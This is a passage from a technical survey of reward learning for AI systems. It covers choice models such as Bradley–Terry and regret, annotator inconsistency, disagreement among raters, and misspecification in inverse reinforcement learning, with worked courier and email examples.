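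Language models, which cost far less than human writers, wrote most of the demonstrations in these studies. The human-written demonstrations include GSM8K's solutions and the grant abstracts.

### Which assumptions are missing

The IRL theorems assume a reward that is linear in known features and a likelihood with the correct normalising sum. For recovering the true reward, they also assume a soft-optimal expert.

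| Method | Reward | Sum over all responses | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zeng and colleagues | Neural network | Approximated with the policy's samples | Soft-optimal, relative to the starting model |
| Li, Vu and colleagues | Derived from the policy network | Exact, one token at a time | Soft-optimal |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Neural network | Replaced by a classifier | Approximately optimal |
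| Wiliński and colleagues | 44 fixed terms, then a nonlinear function | Replaced by a classifier | No specific model |
| Bou and colleagues | Neural network | Replaced by a classifier | No specific model |

The multiplication task severely violates soft-optimality because an expert who never makes a mistake would need an infinite reward gap between right and wrong answers, while the theorems require bounded rewards. The judge still works because it only has to recognise correct answers, not estimate the gap.

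PARED retains one link to the theory, which is the same kind of feature matching as in min-max IRL. With equal weight on both sources, its classifier can do no better than chance exactly when each of the 44 terms has the same average in demonstrations and model responses. But when Wiliński and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model, the distance between the two feature distributions grew during training, even though the win rate rose. So closer imitation of the expert in these features can't explain PARED's best result.

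## How people choose, and what a wrong choice model does

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(reward). In experiments, people often judge behaviour by something other than its total reward, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. Some departures from the model only distort the scale of the estimated reward, but others reverse its sign, in which case more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

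### Total reward or good decisions?

The courier from the earlier example earns 1 at once if she drives directly. If she goes to the bridge, she earns nothing until she makes a delivery worth 4. Suppose people compare two clips that show only her first move. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the direct drive. But someone who knows the map may prefer the move to the bridge, because it is the better decision.

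Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret. Here the word means the value that the moves in a clip give up compared with the best available moves:

regret = Σ_h [V(s_h) − Q(s_h, a_h)],

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the best action. People prefer the first of two clips with probability σ(regret of the second − regret of the first). With a discount factor of 0.5, the direct drive has a regret of 1 and the move to the bridge has none, so 73% of people should prefer the bridge.

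To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. They explained the rewards as sums of money, so they knew the true reward function. Each person then compared 40–50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

On held-out comparisons, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. The regret model is therefore better, but it still predicts individual answers poorly. The participants had also just practised driving the van, which may have encouraged them to judge decisions instead of outcomes.

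The difference affected the learned policies mainly when data were scarce. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with 18 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did with 180 or more.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. In the courier example, the learner would recover, up to a constant, the shaped reward from the discussion of demonstrations, which fails when the bridge closes. A wrong choice model can therefore give comparisons the same weakness as demonstrations.

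The two models agree when people judge a single response to a prompt, because nothing happens after the response, but they can differ when people judge part of a longer conversation.

### Teaching people the model

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with similar driving tasks in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They changed what people saw, the training people received or the question people answered, and checked whether the answers moved towards a target model.

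| Change | Target | Participants (changed, control) | Closer to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's score | Total reward | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate the score | Total reward | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it on one task, test on another | Total reward | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
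| | Regret | 10, 10 | No |
| Reword the question | Total reward | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly |

Displaying the score requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Rewording the question is the easiest change. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to steer people towards total reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In another test with random transitions, a question meant to steer people towards a third model moved them significantly towards regret instead.

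The p-values probably overstate the evidence from the smaller groups, because the tests treat each comparison as independent even though every person supplied dozens. Closer agreement with a choice model also didn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to use total reward followed it more closely, yet the reward learned from their answers produced worse driving than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is that comparisons of total reward don't always identify the best policy. For example, if all clips have the same length, such comparisons can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 1 per step, but under the bonus the best policy is for the van never to arrive.

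### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model allows low agreement between a person's two answers to the same comparison. If the person picks the better response with probability p each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p = 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Inconsistent answers contradict the model only if they follow a pattern that the reward gap doesn't explain.

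*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same person can give very different ratings to the same or equivalent content. It examines numerical ratings, not comparisons, in two datasets. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The paper identifies three pairs of these prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

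The errors also tended to go in one direction. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The proofs require errors to cancel as data accumulate, and they won't if inconsistent people are biased towards leniency. But at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

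Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a better noise model, such as one that gives each annotator a separate consistency β, still treats an answer with no preference behind it as a noisy measurement of a preference. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### When people disagree

Suppose half of all raters rank three emails in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, so the learner scores all three emails equally, although no rater considers them equal. Rankings of all three would reveal the split, because B never comes first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a population and that rankings of at least three responses are needed.

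Groups can also produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. If a third of people rank the emails A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A cycle in the pooled answers may therefore come from several sensible rankings instead of random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to the choices of language models, which now replace human raters in many experiments.

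### Goals or mistakes?

One could hope to learn from data how people err as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. Since the learner observes only the resulting policy, very different pairs fit equally well. A courier who always takes the bridge might

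- want what lies beyond the bridge and plan well,
- want nothing and take the bridge by reflex, or
- want to avoid the bridge and always choose the worst action for her goals.

For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy. Potential shaping also leaves a reward ambiguous, but a learner can often resolve that ambiguity by watching the expert in other environments. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the reflex and the perverse planner can fit whatever the expert does there too.

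Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. A program for the reflex needs little more than the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few instructions, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human biases is longer than the absurd ones, which they support with examples but do not prove.

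They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and don't come from observation. One such assumption is that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(reward), so they choose better options more often. Learning from comparisons requires this assumption too, since a rater who always picked the worse response would produce the same data as a sincere rater with the opposite reward.

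### Which errors does IRL tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) determines how wrong a learner's model of the expert can be before learning fails, for three standard models and unlimited demonstrations. It uses two criteria for success: the learned reward must have the same best policies as the true reward, or it must rank all policies in the same order.

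| Assumed expert | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)) | The expert may deviate in any way, provided she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
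| Optimal | None | Not achievable even with the right model |

A learner with the model in the first row treats the expert's most frequent action as the best one. As long as that is true, it finds the best policy, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the exponential formula.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, an impatient courier with a discount factor of 0.2 drives directly, because from the depot a delivery over the bridge is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to her. A learning algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward for reaching the bridge itself infers a reward of at most 1.1 for the delivery. If the developer then plans with a discount factor of 0.9, the learned reward favours the direct route, even though the bridge route is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 under the true reward.

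Skalse and Abate require the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward, so their negative results don't show how much harm a slightly wrong discount factor does. They expect a small error to produce similar policies, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how large the effect is.

### How much harm does a small error do?

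In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

The proof for fixed comparisons shows how both can be true. Suppose people's actual choice probabilities differ from the Bradley–Terry probabilities by at most ε. The noise terms V_i then no longer average zero, but their averages are at most ε in size. Following the same steps with unlimited data gives

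‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ 2ε/γ,

where γ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The error is proportional to ε, but γ can be tiny when reward gaps are large.

Suppose people answer at random 1% of the time, which changes no choice probability by more than half a percentage point. A learner that ignores these random answers estimates a true reward gap of 1 as 0.99, but a true gap of 6 as only 4.9. Estimating large gaps therefore requires a more accurate choice model as well as more data.

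### The wrong choice set

Learning from demonstrations also requires an assumption about what else the expert could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she considered both packs wrongly concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

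The email example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the expert is in a hurry. She can send a saved 300-word courteous letter, C, or type the blunt line, B, but she has no time to write the short courteous note, A. She sends B 73% of the time and C 27% of the time, as the choice model predicts when only B and C are available. The learner assumes that she also considered A. As in the theorems, it limits the length of the weight vector, here to the true value of √5. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives the following estimates.

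| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on courtesy | 2 | −2.2 |
| Weight on length | −1 | 0.4 |
| Reward of A | 1 | −1.8 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of C | −1 | −1.1 |

Both weights have the wrong sign, and the best email is ranked last. The expert never sends A, and the learner's model can only attribute this to her disliking it. Allowing larger weights would improve the fit and make the reversal more extreme. The learner still ranks B above C correctly, because the expert did choose between those two.

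Assuming the wrong choice set isn't always harmful. Freedman and colleagues simulated an expert and a robot in four grid worlds, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch between the expert's choice set and the one the robot assumed. The median loss was zero for every type, because the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter its policy. Losses were by far the largest when the expert had overlooked the best option, the robot assumed she had considered it, and each set also contained options that the other lacked.

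A robot that learns a reward from an expert's choices may assume the expert had more options than they did. If the actual and assumed sets of options both contain the best option and the expert always picks it, this mistake can make the inferred reward worse in one case and better in another. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects cancel on average if each pair of actual and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles exchanged. That symmetry is doubtful for people, who overlook options more often than they have options missing from the robot's model.

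### Are demonstrations more exposed than comparisons?

Comparisons are in most respects easier to interpret than demonstrations. The two responses a rater saw are on record, but the learner has to guess which options an expert considered. Skill also matters less for a rater, who can recognise a good proof without being able to write one. When an expert demonstrates, the learner may mistake inability for dislike. Beliefs matter less too if the rater sees the whole outcome. A courier who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed will head for it, and a learner that assumes she knows will infer that she likes waiting at the depot. Someone who compares two complete recordings can see that in one of them the courier never reaches the customer.

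This protection weakens when people compare fragments. Judging by regret requires beliefs about what would happen after each fragment ends, and the learner doesn't observe those beliefs either. Comparisons also depend on the wording of the question, a problem that demonstrations largely avoid. The data record which responses were on the screen, but not whether the rater read a long one to the end.

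How much harm a wrong reward does also depends on what the developer wants the demonstrations for. To copy the expert in the same environment, a learner only needs to predict her behaviour, and a wrong reward can do that well. In the email example, the reversed weights predict that she sends B 66% of the time, C 23% and A 11%, which is fairly close to what she actually does. The weights do serious damage only when the developer uses them to improve on her choices.

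### Does choosing the questions help?

The questions a learner asks affect how quickly it finds the reward and, if its choice model is wrong, which reward it converges to. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 80% of the votes. A learner that estimates a separate reward for each email and asks about all three pairs equally often will estimate three equal rewards. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, but the actual splits are 80–20, which is a clear sign that the model is wrong.

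If the learner has asked people to compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits their answers perfectly. The estimated gaps are 1.4 each, so the learner predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, but A actually wins 20% of the time. The query rule determines whether the learner detects this error.

- **Uncertainty about the reward gap.** The gap between A and C is the sum of two estimated gaps, so it is the least certain of the three. A learner with this rule asks about A and C next and finds the contradiction.
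- **Uncertainty about the predicted answer.** This is the rule that Asghari and colleagues used. The sigmoid is flatter at the larger gap, so the variance of the prediction for A and C is only about a quarter of that for the other pairs. The learner keeps asking about the pairs it already understands and never checks the one it has wrong.

The second rule is efficient because it relies on the model's predictions for questions that seem settled. A developer could guard against errors in those predictions by choosing some of the comparison pairs at random and checking whether the model predicts the results.

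*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that concentrates labelling where the Bradley–Terry model fits the existing answers badly. Labels from the full process had 93% agreement with human judgement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. But the process also uses language models and retrieves related examples, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of questions. It also corrects or gives less weight to answers that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. If the cycle reflects what people want, this removes the evidence of those preferences.

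The experiments on adaptive comparisons can't settle how often these problems arise, because nearly all of them used a reward model instead of people to make the choices, and a reward model's preferences can't form a cycle.

### Weaker guarantees, no reward, or a richer model

One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. When no candidate is right, maximum likelihood still converges to the one that best predicts the observed choices, and some of the bounds for KL penalties and for demonstrations already measure error relative to the best candidate. But the best candidate may be a bad reward. In the hurried expert's case, the learner finds exactly the best candidate, which ranks the best email last.

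The general preference model has no reward function, so it can represent cyclic preferences, but its estimates still depend on how the developer words the question and who answers it. It also offers no obvious way to learn from demonstrations, because they don't record which of two options a person preferred.

A third response is to estimate people's beliefs and habits along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This can work because it considers only a few kinds of error, and that restriction is itself a normative assumption.

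Economists have estimated such models for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare this work with inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in both fields try to infer what people want from the sequences of choices they make, but economists also model people's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. They often assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out the courier who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed. To drop that assumption, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what the courier says she expects or whether she changes her route when told about the closure.

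A simplified model can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite a project at Google Maps that estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

The two traditions also explain randomness in choices differently. In maximum-entropy IRL, the expert either values randomness for its own sake or makes mistakes. In the economic models, she always chooses what is best for her at that moment, but what is best depends partly on passing circumstances that the researcher can't see. If those circumstances act like the Gumbel disturbances behind the Bradley–Terry formula, both explanations give the same choice probabilities.

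The difference matters when a developer wants to improve on the expert. In the original email example, an assistant that always sends A improves on her only if her other choices are mistakes. If she has good reasons that the assistant can't see, her choices are worth log(exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(−1)) ≈ 1.41 to her on average, and always sending A would lower that to 1.
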